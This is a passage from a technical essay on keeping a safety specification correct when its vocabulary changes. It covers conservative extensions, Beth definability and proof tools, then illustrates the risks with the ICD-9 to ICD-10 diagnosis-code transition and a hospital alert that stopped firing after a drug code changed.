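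*Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies* (Botoeva, Konev and colleagues, 2018) reports that the converse fails for all the standard description logics, the restricted logics behind most ontologies. Suppose the old theory requires every storage cabinet to have a sensor, and the new one requires every cabinet to have a heat sensor and a vapour sensor, where no sensor can be both. A cabinet with only one sensor was acceptable before and is now impossible, so the extension fails the model-based test. But a logic without counting cannot express this difference using only "cabinet" and "sensor", so the extension passes the proof-based test. *Did I Damage my Ontology?* (Ghilardi, Lutz and Wolter, 2006) uses a web services example to make the same point about counting. The example as printed does not quite work, because its new axioms apply only to one special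 kind of service, and other services can still have a single input.

Any pure definition, such as that of $\mathit{OldFlammable}$, is conservative as long as the name is new and the right-hand side doesn't use it. In any model of the new theory, engineers can interpret $\mathit{OldFlammable}$ as the set of liquids with flashpoints below 100°F. This makes the definition true and changes nothing else in the model.

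The requirement for a new name is easy to break. If the engineers had named the new predicate $\mathit{Flammable}$, which already covers liquids with flashpoints up to 199.4°F, the theory would now prove that no liquid has a flashpoint from 100°F to 199.4°F. This would rule out diesel, so every rule about diesel would be vacuously true.

Bridging axioms that are not definitions can do similar damage and be harder to notice. For example, one engineer might write "every Category 3 liquid is old-flammable" as a cautious approximation, and another might copy "every old-flammable liquid has a flashpoint below 100°F" from the regulation. Either axiom is conservative by itself. Together they imply that every Category 3 liquid has a flashpoint below 100°F, a new and false statement about the new model's own terms. The first engineer should have used a separate predicate, "possibly old-flammable",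 for Category 3 liquids.

When an extension is not conservative, it helps to see an example of what it rules out, which Ghilardi and colleagues call a witness concept. In their web-service ontology, a certain service takes an integer and an array as inputs. A developer then adds that it also takes a user ID, which is neither. The witness concept is "a service of this kind whose inputs are all integers or arrays", which was possible before the change but not after it. The developer may well have intended this, and Ghilardi and colleagues leave the decision to her. They also consider a check limited to a chosen set of terms, which would suit engineers who want to protect the terms in a safety specification and let the rest of the model change.

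Conservativity does not guarantee that a definition is correct. Defining $\mathit{OldFlammable}$ as "Category 1 or Category 2" is just as conservative as the correct definition, but it leaves out turpentine.

### When the new vocabulary can define an old term

The safest way to link the two vocabularies is to define an old term in the new vocabulary, but the new vocabulary may not be able to express a definition. Padoa's method can prove that no such definition exists, by finding two situations that agree on everything in the new vocabulary but differ on the old term.

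Ten Cate and Comer (2025), in *Interpolation in First-Order Logic*, illustrate the method with people's heights. Suppose $a$ is taller than $b$, and $b$ is taller than $c$. In a second situation, $b$ and $c$ have swapped places. Person $a$ is the tallest in both, so "tallest" has the same extension, but "taller than" does not. "Taller than" therefore cannot be defined using only "tallest". "Tallest" can be defined using "taller than", since a person is tallest if nobody is taller.

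The Dutch logician Evert Beth arrived at his definability theorem by reflecting on Padoa's method, according to *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (2026). Let $T$ be a theory with both old and new terms, let $\tau$ be the new vocabulary, and let $P$ be an old predicate. Beth's theorem, in the form that engineers need here, is that if no two models of $T$ with the same objects agree on $\tau$ and differ on $P$, there is a formula $\theta$ in the new vocabulary such that

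$$T \models \forall x\;\big(P(x) \leftrightarrow \theta(x)\big)$$

If a first-order definition is impossible, some pair of situations proves it. For example, the two situations might differ only in what container 7 holds.

| | Container 7 holds xylene | Container 7 holds diesel |
|---|---|---|
| Flammable under the old rule | yes | no |
| Category in the new model | 3 | 3 |
| Flashpoint below 100°F | yes | no |

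If the new model records only each container's category and position, every new term has the same value in the two situations but the old term does not, so the old term can't be defined using the new ones.

Adding flashpoint to the vocabulary distinguishes the two situations, but removing one counterexample is not enough. Container colour would also distinguish a red drum of xylene from a blue drum of diesel, though it would fail if both drums were red. Flashpoint works because $T$ contains the old rule, under which any two situations with the same flashpoints have the same flammable liquids. Beth's theorem therefore guarantees a definition, which here is "flashpoint below 100°F".

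Engineers can hand this test to an automatic prover. They make a copy of $T$ in which every symbol outside $\tau$ has a new name, so that $P$ becomes $P'$, and ask whether $T$ and its copy together imply $P(x) \to P'(x)$. If the prover finds a model in which this fails, that model contains the pair of situations that rules out a definition. If it finds a proof, the definition is a Craig interpolant, a formula that lies logically between two others and uses only the terms they share. *Interpolation in Classical Propositional Logic* (2025) describes this construction for true-or-false variables. For a single liquid, let $p$ be "flammable under the old rule" and $b$ be "flashpoint below 100°F", and let the theory be $p \leftrightarrow b$. Then

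$$(p \leftrightarrow b)\wedge p \;\Rightarrow\; b \;\Rightarrow\; \big((p' \leftrightarrow b) \to p'\big)$$

and the formula in the middle, $b$, is the definition.

Whether Beth's theorem holds depends on the logic. *Propositional Dynamic Logic has Craig Interpolation* (2025) shows that it holds for propositional dynamic logic, a logic of programs that could suit rules about sequences of actions. It fails for some description logics that can name individual objects, such as "the solvent drum". It also fails for first-order logic when restricted to finite situations. Ten Cate and Comer give the example of finite binary trees whose branches all have the same length. A first-order sentence can express that this length is an even number if it can use an ordering of the tree's nodes, and whether the sentence is true doesn't depend on which ordering is used. No first-order sentence can express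 this without an ordering.

A laboratory is finite, so its engineers could in theory encounter a term that the new vocabulary determines but cannot define in first-order logic. If they can limit the number of containers and the number of values each variable takes, they can write everything in propositional logic, where Beth's definability theorem guarantees a definition, although it might be too long to read.

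### How hard it is to check an extension

If a bridging axiom is a definition, checking its form is enough to establish that the extension is conservative. For other bridging axioms, someone must determine whether the extension is conservative, and no algorithm can do this for every theory in first-order logic.

Description logics are more manageable. Ghilardi and colleagues studied ALC, a standard description logic with "and", "or", "not" and statements such as "has some input that is an array". They proved that the problem is decidable but 2ExpTime-complete, so the worst-case time grows roughly like $2^{2^n}$ with the size $n$ of the input. That is about 4 billion at $n=5$ and 18 quintillion at $n=6$. Ordinary questions in ALC, such as whether one category contains another, take only singly exponential time.

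Later researchers worked out how the difficulty depends on what the logic can express. The table combines an overview, *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation* (Jung, Koopmann and Knorr, 2025), with results from *Conservative Extensions in Expressive Description Logics* (Lutz, Walther and Wolter, 2007) and *Conservative Extensions in Horn Description Logics with Inverse Roles* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2020).

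| Logic | Example of what it can express | Deciding conservativity |
|---|---|---|
| EL | "A cabinet with some sensor" | ExpTime |
| EL with inverse relations | "A sensor that some cabinet has" | 2ExpTime |
| ALC | "A cabinet with no vapour sensor" | 2ExpTime |
| ALC with named individuals | "The solvent drum" | 3ExpTime or harder |
| ALC with named individuals, inverse relations and "at most one" | "At most one cabinet has this sensor" | undecidable |
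| ALC, with the model-based definition | as for ALC | undecidable |

Reasoning about named individuals takes a surprising amount of computation. *Separating Data Examples by Description Logic Concepts with Restricted Signatures* (2021) proves the 3ExpTime lower bound using added axioms that name a single object. This matters in practice because it is ordinary for a laboratory rule to mention one particular drum.

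These are worst cases, and there is some good news for small updates. If $T_1$ is the existing ontology and $T_2$ the added axioms, Ghilardi and colleagues give an algorithm for ALC whose running time is at most

$$2^{\,p(|T_1|)\,\cdot\,2^{\,p(|T_2|)}}$$

where $p$ is a polynomial and the bars denote size. The time is doubly exponential only in the size of the additions, so a short patch to a large model costs little more, in principle, than ordinary reasoning about the model. This advantage disappears if the engineers check only a chosen set of terms. The problem is then 2ExpTime-complete even if the addition is a single trivial-looking axiom. Protecting just the safety terms is therefore harder, in the worst case, than protecting the whole old vocabulary.

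Large medical vocabularies often avoid the worst cases because their definitions are simple and never circular. Botoeva and colleagues present polynomial-time algorithms for ontologies of this kind in EL. *Logical Difference Computation with CEX2.5*, by Konev, Ludwig and Wolter, describes a program that compares two versions of such an ontology and reports statements in the shared vocabulary that follow from one but not the other. They tried it on versions of the US National Cancer Institute's ontology. For a safety specification, such a report would be more useful than a list of edited definitions, because an edit to one term can change what follows about another.

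### Tools that generate the obligations

PVS is a specification language and prover from SRI International. *Theory Interpretations in PVS* (Owre and Shankar, 2001) describes an extension that generates proof obligations, the statements a user must prove for a translation. The user lists what each old symbol becomes, and PVS substitutes these expressions into the axioms to produce the obligations. For example, Muñoz translates the algebraic axioms for a group into multiplication of nonzero real numbers. One obligation is that every number $x$ has some $y$ with $xy=1$, which he can prove only because zero is excluded.

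Users can easily get fewer proof obligations than they expect. If they leave a symbol untranslated, PVS keeps any axiom that mentions it as an axiom, without requiring a proof. Filling in a theory's parameters looks much like translating its symbols, but Muñoz warns that it generates no obligations for the theory's axioms. He adds that PVS generates none for an axiom such as $1=0$, probably because it has no symbol to translate. An engineer should therefore compare the obligations with the axioms before concluding that a translation has passed.

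MMT is a logic-independent system for organising theories. It represents a theory morphism as a "view", which must give an expression in the new theory for every symbol of the old one, according to *A Scalable Module System* (2011). This rules out the untranslated symbols that PVS allows. MMT stores theories and the morphisms between them as a graph, and *Towards MKM in the Large* (2010) describes how definitions and theorems pass along its edges. The successive versions of a world model could be stored as such a graph, with one view for each revision. Because morphisms compose, engineers could translate a specification across several revisions without a new proof for the combined translation.

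The prover Isabelle has a similar feature called a locale, a named set of assumptions with the theorems that follow from them. To use those theorems elsewhere, the user says what each symbol stands for and proves the translated assumptions. Isabelle also distinguishes definitions from axioms. It checks that a definition introduces a new name and does not define that name in terms of itself, whereas it accepts axioms without proof.

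The Heterogeneous Tool Set (Hets) applies the theory of institutions. It accepts DOL, a standard language for linking ontologies, models and specifications that may use different logics. Users can declare in DOL that one theory translates into another or that an extension is conservative, and Hets passes the resulting proof obligations to suitable provers. Hets would suit a safety specification whose categories come from an OWL ontology and whose rules about time need a richer logic.

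### Consistent axioms and true ones

Every one of these tools will accept a bad translation if the new theory contradicts itself, because anything follows from a contradiction. Muñoz gives an example from a widely cited paper of 1999. One of its axioms concerned a function $C$ from real numbers to whole numbers:

$$x < y \;\Rightarrow\; C(x) < C(y)$$

This axiom cannot be satisfied, though it looks harmless. There are infinitely many real numbers between 0 and 1, and each would need its own whole number between $C(0)$ and $C(1)$. L. Pike discovered the error by looking for an interpretation that satisfied the axiom. With $\le$ on the right, rounding down to the nearest whole number would have worked. Engineers can check a new theory the same way, by describing one concrete laboratory and proving that every axiom is true of it.

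A consistent theory can still exclude situations that it ought to allow. Owre and Shankar describe a theory of clock synchronisation that its developers had shown to be consistent, although one wrong symbol in it ruled out perfectly synchronised clocks. They compare interpretation to testing, because trying to fit a theory to particular situations shows which ones it permits. Engineers could try to fit the robot's specification to a laboratory that contains diesel. The attempt would fail if somebody had reused the name "flammable" for the old definition.

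Some axioms are also claims about physical objects, which a prover cannot check. "Container 7 has a flashpoint of 130°F" may come from a data sheet for diesel. If someone has topped it up with petrol, the flashpoint could be far below 100°F. The definition of "old-flammable" and every proof that used it would still be correct, but the robot would carry the container past a lit burner.

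## The change from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes

Because a prover cannot check facts about containers or patients, someone has to measure how often a translated predicate applies to the right ones. The largest set of such measurements comes from medicine. On 1 October 2015, American hospitals and doctors stopped recording diagnoses in ICD-9-CM, the US version of the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, and began using ICD-10-CM. According to *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2018), a guide from the CDC, the US public-health agency, the number of codes grew from about 14,500 to about 70,000.

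### Patient groups defined by lists of codes

Researchers and hospital software usually work with lists of codes. In *Trends in Opioid Use Disorder in the Veterans Health Administration, 2005-2022*, for example, a patient $p$ counts as having the disorder in a given year if a clinician recorded at least one code $c$ from a list $L$:

$$\mathit{Disorder}(p) \;:=\; \exists c\,\big(\mathit{Recorded}(p,c)\wedge c\in L\big)$$

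The ICD-9 list contained the codes beginning with 304.0 or 305.5, except two for patients in remission. The ICD-10 list contained the codes beginning with F11.1 or F11.2, again without the remission codes.

Hospitals also use lists of diagnosis codes to define quality indicators, such as the number of patients whose records show a serious complication. Software may alert a doctor when a listed code appears in a patient's record. If the translated list lacks a code, the alert misses some patients, and if it includes an extra code, the alert goes off for the wrong ones.

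*Impact of Recreational Cannabis Legalization on Opioid Prescribing and Opioid-Related Hospital Visits*, a study of hospital visits in Colorado, deliberately used a broad, approximate list of codes because matching ICD-9 to ICD-10 exactly was difficult. The list included every code beginning with F11, even the remission codes that the veterans' study left out. Such an over-approximation suits an alert better than a count, because every wrongly included patient inflates the count.

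### How the General Equivalence Mappings work

The official translation tables are the General Equivalence Mappings, or GEMs. The forward file gives plausible ICD-10 translations for every ICD-9 code, and the backward file gives plausible ICD-9 translations for every ICD-10 code. CDC avoids calling the GEMs a crosswalk, a common name for such tables, because the word suggests that codes translate the same way in both directions.

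Each row pairs one code with one translation and ends in five digits.

| Digit | Name | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approximate | 1 if the two meanings differ | "Microscopic haematuria" has three ICD-10 translations, all narrower |
| 2 | No map | 1 if no acceptable translation exists | ICD-9 has no code for taking too little of an antidepressant |
| 3 | Combination | 1 if the translation needs several codes together | "Severe sepsis with septic shock" becomes "severe sepsis" and "septic shock" |
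| 4 | Scenario | Which variant of the diagnosis the row belongs to | One ICD-10 code covers poisoning by either of two drug families, which have separate ICD-9 codes |
| 5 | Choice list | Which part of the combination the row supplies | A skull fracture with bleeding needs one fracture code and one of six bleeding codes |

Most entries have the approximate flag on. The US health department's *General Equivalence Mappings Documentation for Technical Users* explains that the flag depends on a code's complete meaning, including its notes and index entries, so two codes with the same title can still be only approximate translations. For example, "Other specified bacterial diseases" exists in both versions, but the ICD-10 code includes rhinoscleroma, a chronic infection of the nose, which has its own code in ICD-9.

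Any category for "other" cases has this weakness, because the set of cases it covers changes whenever editors add or remove a neighbouring category. Such changes are easy to overlook. For example, the text of CDC's guide refers to two translations for microscopic haematuria (blood in the urine that is visible only under a microscope), but its table lists three. This is probably because editors split R31.2 into R31.21 and R31.29 after the text was written.

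HHS gives examples of approximate entries in which the original code is broader than its translation, narrower than it, or only overlaps with it. All of them are flagged 1, so a program cannot tell from the flag whether a substitution would widen or narrow a rule, which safety engineers would need to know.

A program that ignores the combination flag can treat codes that are required together as alternatives. ICD-9 has a single code for meningitis caused by the fungus *Histoplasma duboisii*. Its ICD-10 translation combines B39.5, for the fungal infection, with G02, for meningitis in various infectious diseases. If the program treats those two rows as alternatives, a list meant for one rare illness will include every patient with G02.

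### One diagnosis there and back

Translating a code and then translating the result back shows what the tables lose.

| Starting code | Translation | Translation back | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| K83.1, obstruction of bile duct (ICD-10) | 576.2, obstruction of bile duct | K83.1 | Nothing |
| S35.411A, laceration of right renal artery (ICD-10) | 902.41, injury to renal artery | S35.403A, unspecified injury of unspecified renal artery | The side and the type of injury are gone |
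| 642.62, eclampsia, delivered, with postpartum complication (ICD-9) | O15.2, eclampsia in the puerperium | 642.44, 642.64, 642.72 or 642.74 | The starting code is not among the four |

The translated renal artery code does not specify a side because HHS holds that a translation should not add detail the original lacked. It makes exceptions when the new vocabulary has no general code. For example, ICD-9 has one code for third-degree skin loss on the abdomen, but ICD-10 distinguishes burns from chemical corrosion, so the forward file lists both.

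The eclampsia example is worse, because one of the four codes returned, 642.44, is for mild or unspecified pre-eclampsia, a different diagnosis. ICD-9 sorts complications of pregnancy by whether the patient gave birth during that episode of care, while ICD-10 mostly sorts them by trimester, and neither can be inferred from the other. HHS could have linked every code for a complication to every other, but it used fixed rules to limit the number of alternatives. Under those rules, "unspecified trimester" and "unspecified episode of care" translate only to each other, although HHS acknowledges that they are not equivalent.

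The direction of translation matters even more for a list than for a single record. Suppose an alert for renal artery injuries has a list that contains 902.41. The forward file offers only S35.403A, so the translated alert would miss a patient with a laceration of the right renal artery. The programmer should instead collect every ICD-10 code that the backward file translates to a code on the old list, a method that CDC calls reverse lookup:

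$$L' = \{\,t : \mathrm{back}(t)\in L\,\}$$

This is the exact translation $P'(t)=P(a(t))$, where the backward file is the function $a$ that maps new states to old ones. It matches lacerations on both sides.

However, the backward file sometimes maps one ICD-10 code to several ICD-9 codes. For example, G92, "Toxic encephalopathy", has three ICD-9 translations. If the old list contained only one of them, the programmer has to choose between the "some" translation, which includes G92, and the "all" translation, which leaves it out.

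Even the "some" translation can miss patients, because HHS built the mapping to offer useful translations and omits those it considers less close. Type 1 diabetes with high blood sugar, E10.65, translates back to a code for diabetes "with other specified manifestations". HHS deliberately leaves out 250.03, the code for uncontrolled type 1 diabetes without complications, so an alert for uncontrolled diabetes that relied on reverse lookup of 250.03 alone would not include E10.65. An over-approximation can miss cases when the mapping behind it leaves out possible translations.

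Payment systems need a single translation for each code, so CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, also published one-to-one tables, described in its *ICD-10-CM/PCS to ICD-9-CM Reimbursement Mappings* (2015). A translation that is acceptable for paying a bill may be wrong for an alert. If an insurer pays the same amount for all three translations of G92, it can choose any of them, but they still describe different illnesses.

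### Tangled codes and misclassified patients

Researchers at the University of Illinois at Chicago measured how complicated these mappings were in *The discriminatory cost of ICD-10-CM transition between clinical specialties* (2013). They represented diagnoses as points in a network and translations as arrows, and combined this network with a state's Medicaid bills for emergency care. They sorted the codes into five patterns: equivalent codes, one code to several, several codes to one, no translation, and "convoluted". In a convoluted mapping, several codes on each side translate to and from one another without matching one to one. *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification* uses the same five patterns.

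According to the trade publication Becker's ASC Review, 36 percent of the codes had convoluted mappings. The share ranged from 5 percent in haematology to 60 percent in obstetrics and injuries. Diagnoses with convoluted mappings accounted for 27 percent of emergency department costs.

These figures show where people need to check the translation, but they are not error rates. The codes for placenta praevia without bleeding do not match one to one, because ICD-9 divides them by delivery and ICD-10 by trimester. A list of codes for all patients with this diagnosis still translates exactly, since every code in one set corresponds to some code in the other and the diagnosis is unchanged. A list for patients who gave birth during their stay does not, because the ICD-10 codes do not record whether they did. The difficulty therefore depends on which patients the list is meant to include as well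 as on the codes.

Fung, Richesson and colleagues (2016), in *Preparing for the ICD-10-CM Transition*, tested automatic translation on complete lists. They took 32 lists of ICD-9 codes from clinical trials, translated each with four methods based on the GEMs, and measured precision and recall. Precision is the share of the codes in the translated list that belong there. Recall is the share of the correct codes that the list contains. The F-score combines them:

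$$F=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The best method, forward-backward mapping, used both files and scored 0.67. If precision and recall were equal, that score would mean a third of the correct codes were missing and a third of the listed codes were wrong. Two other methods found more of the correct codes but also more wrong ones, and scored 0.62 and 0.60. The differences among these three methods were not statistically significant. Simple forward mapping did worse than forward-backward mapping on all three measures, as the renal artery example suggests.

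For a list of hazards, the aggressive methods may be the better choice despite their lower scores, because the F-score treats a missing code and an unnecessary one as equally bad. Fung and colleagues say the choice depends on the relative importance of precision and recall. They also found that every method needed some human checking.

*Effect of vocabulary mapping for conditions on phenotype cohorts* (Hripcsak, Levine and colleagues, 2018) counted patients instead of codes, and its results look much better. The researchers converted the ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes in a New York hospital database of more than five million patients into SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for health records, using a mapping from a research network called OHDSI. They then translated the code lists for nine sets of patients, such as those with appendicitis or type 2 diabetes, and compared the patients each translated list found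 with those found using the original codes.

The error here is the number of patients wrongly included or left out, divided by the number of true cases. It can exceed 100 percent if a list wrongly includes more patients than there are true cases.

| List | Records searched | Largest error for any of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| SNOMED list, built by hand to copy the ICD-9 list | ICD-9 | under 0.15% |
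| SNOMED list, direct matches only, built automatically | ICD-9 | almost 10% |
| SNOMED list, direct matches and all narrower terms, built automatically | ICD-9 | over 250% |
| SNOMED list, built by hand to follow the original authors' intent | ICD-9 and ICD-10 | 0.26% |
| Original ICD-9 list, with no ICD-10 codes | ICD-9 and ICD-10 | 2.2% |

Four of the nine lists translated perfectly. The other five lost accuracy where ICD codes on the list became the same SNOMED term as codes that were not on it. For example, the list for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder included ICD-9 code 314.0 but excluded the narrower 314.00, and both became "child attention deficit disorder". No list of SNOMED terms could include one code without the other, just as no combination of OSHA's new categories separates turpentine from paint thinner. The researchers left the term out of the translated list because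 hospitals cannot bill for 314.0 and so probably use it less.

In the last row of the table, a list that ignored ICD-10 still had an error of at most 2.2 percent. This low error should be read with caution, because the database held about 30 years of ICD-9 codes and less than three years of ICD-10 codes. A patient counted if any listed code had ever appeared in the record, so someone with a chronic illness would usually have several chances to qualify. The study therefore gives good evidence that carefully translated lists can find the right patients in a long record, but much weaker evidence about an alert that has to act on today's diagnosis.

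Hripcsak and colleagues also built the extended standard used to judge the ICD-10 results, based on their own reading of what the original authors intended. This may have made their hand-built lists look slightly better than an independent judge would have found them.

*An administrative data merging solution for dealing with missing data* also describes a "seamless transition" to ICD-10, for a method that fills gaps in a clinical registry. But a mapping can cover most codes and still lose detail, as *Lost in transformation* found for 585 kidney-related codes. Phecodes, which are broad groups of diagnoses for research, covered 95 percent of them, but one phecode combined 51 different codes. SNOMED CT covered only 35 percent, though mostly one-to-one.

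Detail can also be lost when a translation passes through an intermediate vocabulary. *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes* linked 82,287 ICD-10 codes to phecodes through ICD-9 and included approximate translations. Any distinction that ICD-9 lacks is lost at the first step, even if phecodes could have expressed it.

Hand-built code lists for quality indicators also need checking. *Trends in Severe Maternal Morbidity in the US Across the Transition* checked CDC's lists for life-threatening complications of childbirth by translating codes in both directions between ICD-9 and ICD-10. The researchers added 83 missing codes to the ICD-10 list and dropped 16 that did not fit. They also added 23 codes to the ICD-9 list and dropped 11, so a perfect translation of the original ICD-9 list would have preserved its omissions.

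### Coding the same death certificates twice

A count of patients can change because the translation is wrong, because clinicians record illnesses differently, or because more people are ill. American statisticians had already separated some of these reasons during an earlier change, when death statistics switched from the international ICD-9 (about 5,000 categories) to the international ICD-10 (about 8,000), starting with deaths in 1999. They took death certificates from 1996 that already had an ICD-9 cause of death and assigned each an ICD-10 cause as well.

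Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, report the results for 1,852,671 of that year's 2,314,690 deaths. For each cause $i$, they calculated a comparability ratio:

$$C_i=\frac{\text{deaths from cause } i \text{ under ICD-10}}{\text{deaths from cause } i \text{ under ICD-9}}$$

Because the certificates were identical, the ratio could not reflect any change in health or in what doctors wrote.

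| Cause of death | Ratio | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.6957 | Coders now attribute more of these deaths to another illness that led to the pneumonia |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | Deaths moved in from "presenile dementia" |
| Septicaemia | 1.1949 | Deaths moved in from pneumonia and septic shock |
| Tuberculosis | 0.8547 | Unspecified lupus moved out, a new category took some deaths, and the software made an error |
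| Heart disease | 0.9858 | Coders now prefer a more specific cause to "cardiac arrest" |
| Cancer | 1.0068 | Deaths moved in and out in nearly equal numbers |

For influenza and pneumonia together, the ratio was 0.6982, so an unadjusted comparison of 1998 with 1999 would have shown a fall of about 30 percent due only to the change in coding. The cause was a change to the rule for choosing one underlying cause of death when a certificate lists several. If a certificate mentions both a stroke and pneumonia, for example, ICD-10 treats the pneumonia as a consequence and counts the death under stroke. ICD-9 applied this rule to far fewer conditions. A table matching the pneumonia codes, 480–486 in ICD-9 and J12–J18 in ICD-10, would have looked sensible but would not have shown this change.

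A robot's specification could fail in the same way. Suppose a container holds a mixture and the software records only its "main" liquid. If a new version records the largest liquid by volume instead of the most hazardous one, "flammable" will apply to fewer containers even though the definition of each liquid hasn't changed.

The number of deaths coded to Alzheimer's disease rose for a different reason. ICD-9 coders required a definite diagnosis and placed phrases such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" under presenile dementia, while ICD-10 coders accept any mention of Alzheimer's. About 95 percent of the increase came from deaths that had been coded as presenile dementia under ICD-9.

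This also made the ratio unstable, because doctors were increasingly using the less definite phrases. Under ICD-9, 21,397 deaths in 1996 were coded as Alzheimer's disease and 11,877 as presenile dementia. Dividing their sum by the Alzheimer's figure gives 1.56, close to the published ratio. The same calculation for 1998 gives 1.69, and Anderson and colleagues thought the ratio for 1999 might be as high as 1.8 or 1.9. Multiplying the 1998 Alzheimer's figure by the published ratio would have given an estimate about 3,100 deaths too low.

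CDC recommends multiplying the 1998 death rates by the comparability ratios before comparing them with the 1999 rates, but warns that the ratios may not suit particular ages, races or sexes. A correction factor depends on the mix of cases used to calculate it. A robot that moved from a teaching laboratory to a fuel depot would likewise need a new estimate of how often its old and new categories disagree.

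A ratio close to 1 is also weak evidence that a translation is accurate. Cancer's ratio was 1.0068 because the deaths that moved in from pneumonia nearly balanced those that moved out to HIV. A stable total may be enough for public-health officials, but a safety rule has to apply to the right cases. Anderson and colleagues give a more useful figure for heart disease, where 98 percent of the deaths classified there under ICD-9 stayed there under ICD-10.

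Software did most of the recoding and rejected about 20 percent of the certificates, including many that involved rare causes, drug reactions or complications of surgery. Staff had coded only 13,703 of the rejected certificates by hand when the results came out, so the rest were missing from the sample. The omission probably had little effect on the ratios for common diseases, and Anderson and colleagues did not publish ratios for causes with too little data. But the missing cases were often the hardest to classify, and someone checking a safety rule would most want to see those.

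### Separating translation errors from coding habits

Double coding isolates the effect of new categories and rules because the doctors' words stay the same. For the same reason, it cannot measure how recording habits change once people start using a new system. After October 2015, clinicians and coders had to learn the new vocabulary while they worked.

*Impact of ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM coding transition on trauma hospitalization trends* followed hospital stays for injuries among adults aged 19 to 44 in 12 states from 2011 to 2017. The researchers fitted trends before and after the switch to ICD-10-CM and looked for a sudden jump between them. Recorded rates rose for several categories, including traumatic brain injury, mild injuries, and injuries from firearms and drowning, and fell for some others. Actual injury rates are unlikely to have changed so abruptly in all these ways, so most of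 the jumps probably came from coding. The method can't show whether a faulty list of codes or a new coding habit caused any particular jump.

One of the study's results does point to coding habits. Hospitals are supposed to record an external cause, such as a fall or a car crash, alongside the injury. The share of stays with any such code dropped by 3.7 percent in the month of the change. Translating the code list could not recover those cases, because nobody had entered a code. According to *Why is the data quality of hospital morbidity so heterogeneous?*, coders in Portugal, which began its change in 2016, reported a temporary fall in quality while they adapted. Such reports are subjective, but they fit the American data.

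The researchers who studied complications of childbirth used deaths in hospital as a control. Hospitals record a death without a diagnosis code, so the new codes could not affect the count. If recorded complications had jumped in October 2015 while deaths continued on their old trend, the change of codes would have been the likely explanation. A robot's engineers could use a similar control, such as a count of vapour-sensor alarms, to tell whether a sudden fall in "flammable liquid" incidents is real.

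Combining these methods gives a clearer picture than any one of them. Double coding measures the effect of the new definitions, and an outcome that doesn't depend on diagnosis codes helps to rule out a real change in health. Much of the remaining change comes from coding habits. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* found that, apart from studies of mapping and disease tracking, much of the evidence on the change was qualitative. Few articles looked at the longer term.

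The codes kept changing after 2015. In October 2020, editors split the code for poisoning by synthetic opioids into three, for fentanyl, tramadol and other synthetic opioids. Casillas, Scholl and colleagues (2022) found in *Analysis of trends and usage of ICD-10-CM discharge diagnosis codes for poisonings* that, after the split, 76 percent of emergency visits for synthetic opioid overdoses had the fentanyl code. A list that named the old code in full would have needed an update. The Colorado researchers had used a pattern for every code beginning with T404, which would have matched the new codes automatically. But such patterns also match any unrelated codes that editors later add under the same prefix.

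### The next change, to ICD-11

The World Health Organization brought ICD-11 into effect in January 2022, and countries are adopting it at their own pace. American hospitals still record diagnoses in ICD-10-CM, so they have time to prepare translations. *On embedding-based automatic mapping of clinical classification system* tests software for matching ICD versions, but describes the task as still mostly manual.

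Early counts look encouraging. *Assessing the impact of transitioning to 11th revision of the International Classification* reports how 29,172 ICD-10-CM codes, fewer than half the total, translate to ICD-11:

| Number of ICD-11 codes found | ICD-10-CM codes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 927 | 3.2% |
| One | 24,792 | 85.0% |
| More than one | 3,453 | 11.8% |

"One" means only that the table lists a single translation; the two codes may still differ in meaning. A detailed diagnosis may have just one translation because the new code is broader, as with the renal artery.

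When a diagnosis translates to several codes, software has to keep them together. ICD-10-CM has one code, E13.620, for certain kinds of diabetes with dermatitis. Its ICD-11 translation uses two codes, 5A13 for the diabetes and EB90.0 for diabetic skin lesions. The study used these translations to calculate comorbidity indices, which score patients by their other illnesses and distinguish diabetes with complications from diabetes without them. A program that kept only 5A13 would still count the patient as diabetic but would lose the complication.

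## Testing a translated specification on cases

Engineers can look for errors in a translated safety specification before anyone relies on it by running the old and new versions on the same cases, much as statisticians coded the same death certificates twice. Many studies of the move to ICD-10 began only after hospitals had switched. A hospital in Boston changed a code without comparing the old and new versions, and a safety reminder stopped working for new patients.

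### The amiodarone alert

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, often disturbs the thyroid. Software at Brigham and Women's Hospital reminded doctors to order a thyroid test for any patient who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. In November 2009, staff changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the reminder, which kept checking for code 40.

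Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) report in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* that one of them found the fault by chance in February 2013, more than three years later. He was demonstrating the software when the reminder did not appear for test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital corrected the rule the next day.

The failure was hard to see because it was gradual. Patients who were already taking amiodarone kept code 40, so the reminder still worked for them. New patients had code 7099, but the reminder would not have fired in their first year anyway. After that, the number of reminders slowly fell as patients with code 40 stopped taking the drug and new patients started. The reminder fired 23,519 times over the period, and Wright and colleagues estimate from its earlier and later rates that it should have fired 33,293 times. About 29 percent of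 the expected reminders were therefore missing, though the number of patients affected was smaller than the number of missing reminders because one patient can trigger many.

They also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for hospitals' clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction of this general kind, and about two-thirds had them at least once a year. Eighteen said that changes to codes or data fields had contributed. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users and only nine from ongoing testing. The replies came through a mailing list, and people with a malfunction to report were probably more likely to answer, so the survey is poor evidence of how common the problem is, but it does show that the Boston hospital was not unusual. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, later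 found similar failures across organisations and software systems, including failures after updates to code sets.

### Replaying recorded histories

The most obvious test is to replay old records under both versions of a rule and compare the results. This would have caught the amiodarone fault only if hospital staff had first rewritten the records with code 7099. Every record from before November 2009 contained code 40, so without that change the reminder would have worked on all of them. In the rewritten records, one patient overdue for a thyroid test would have been enough to reveal the fault.

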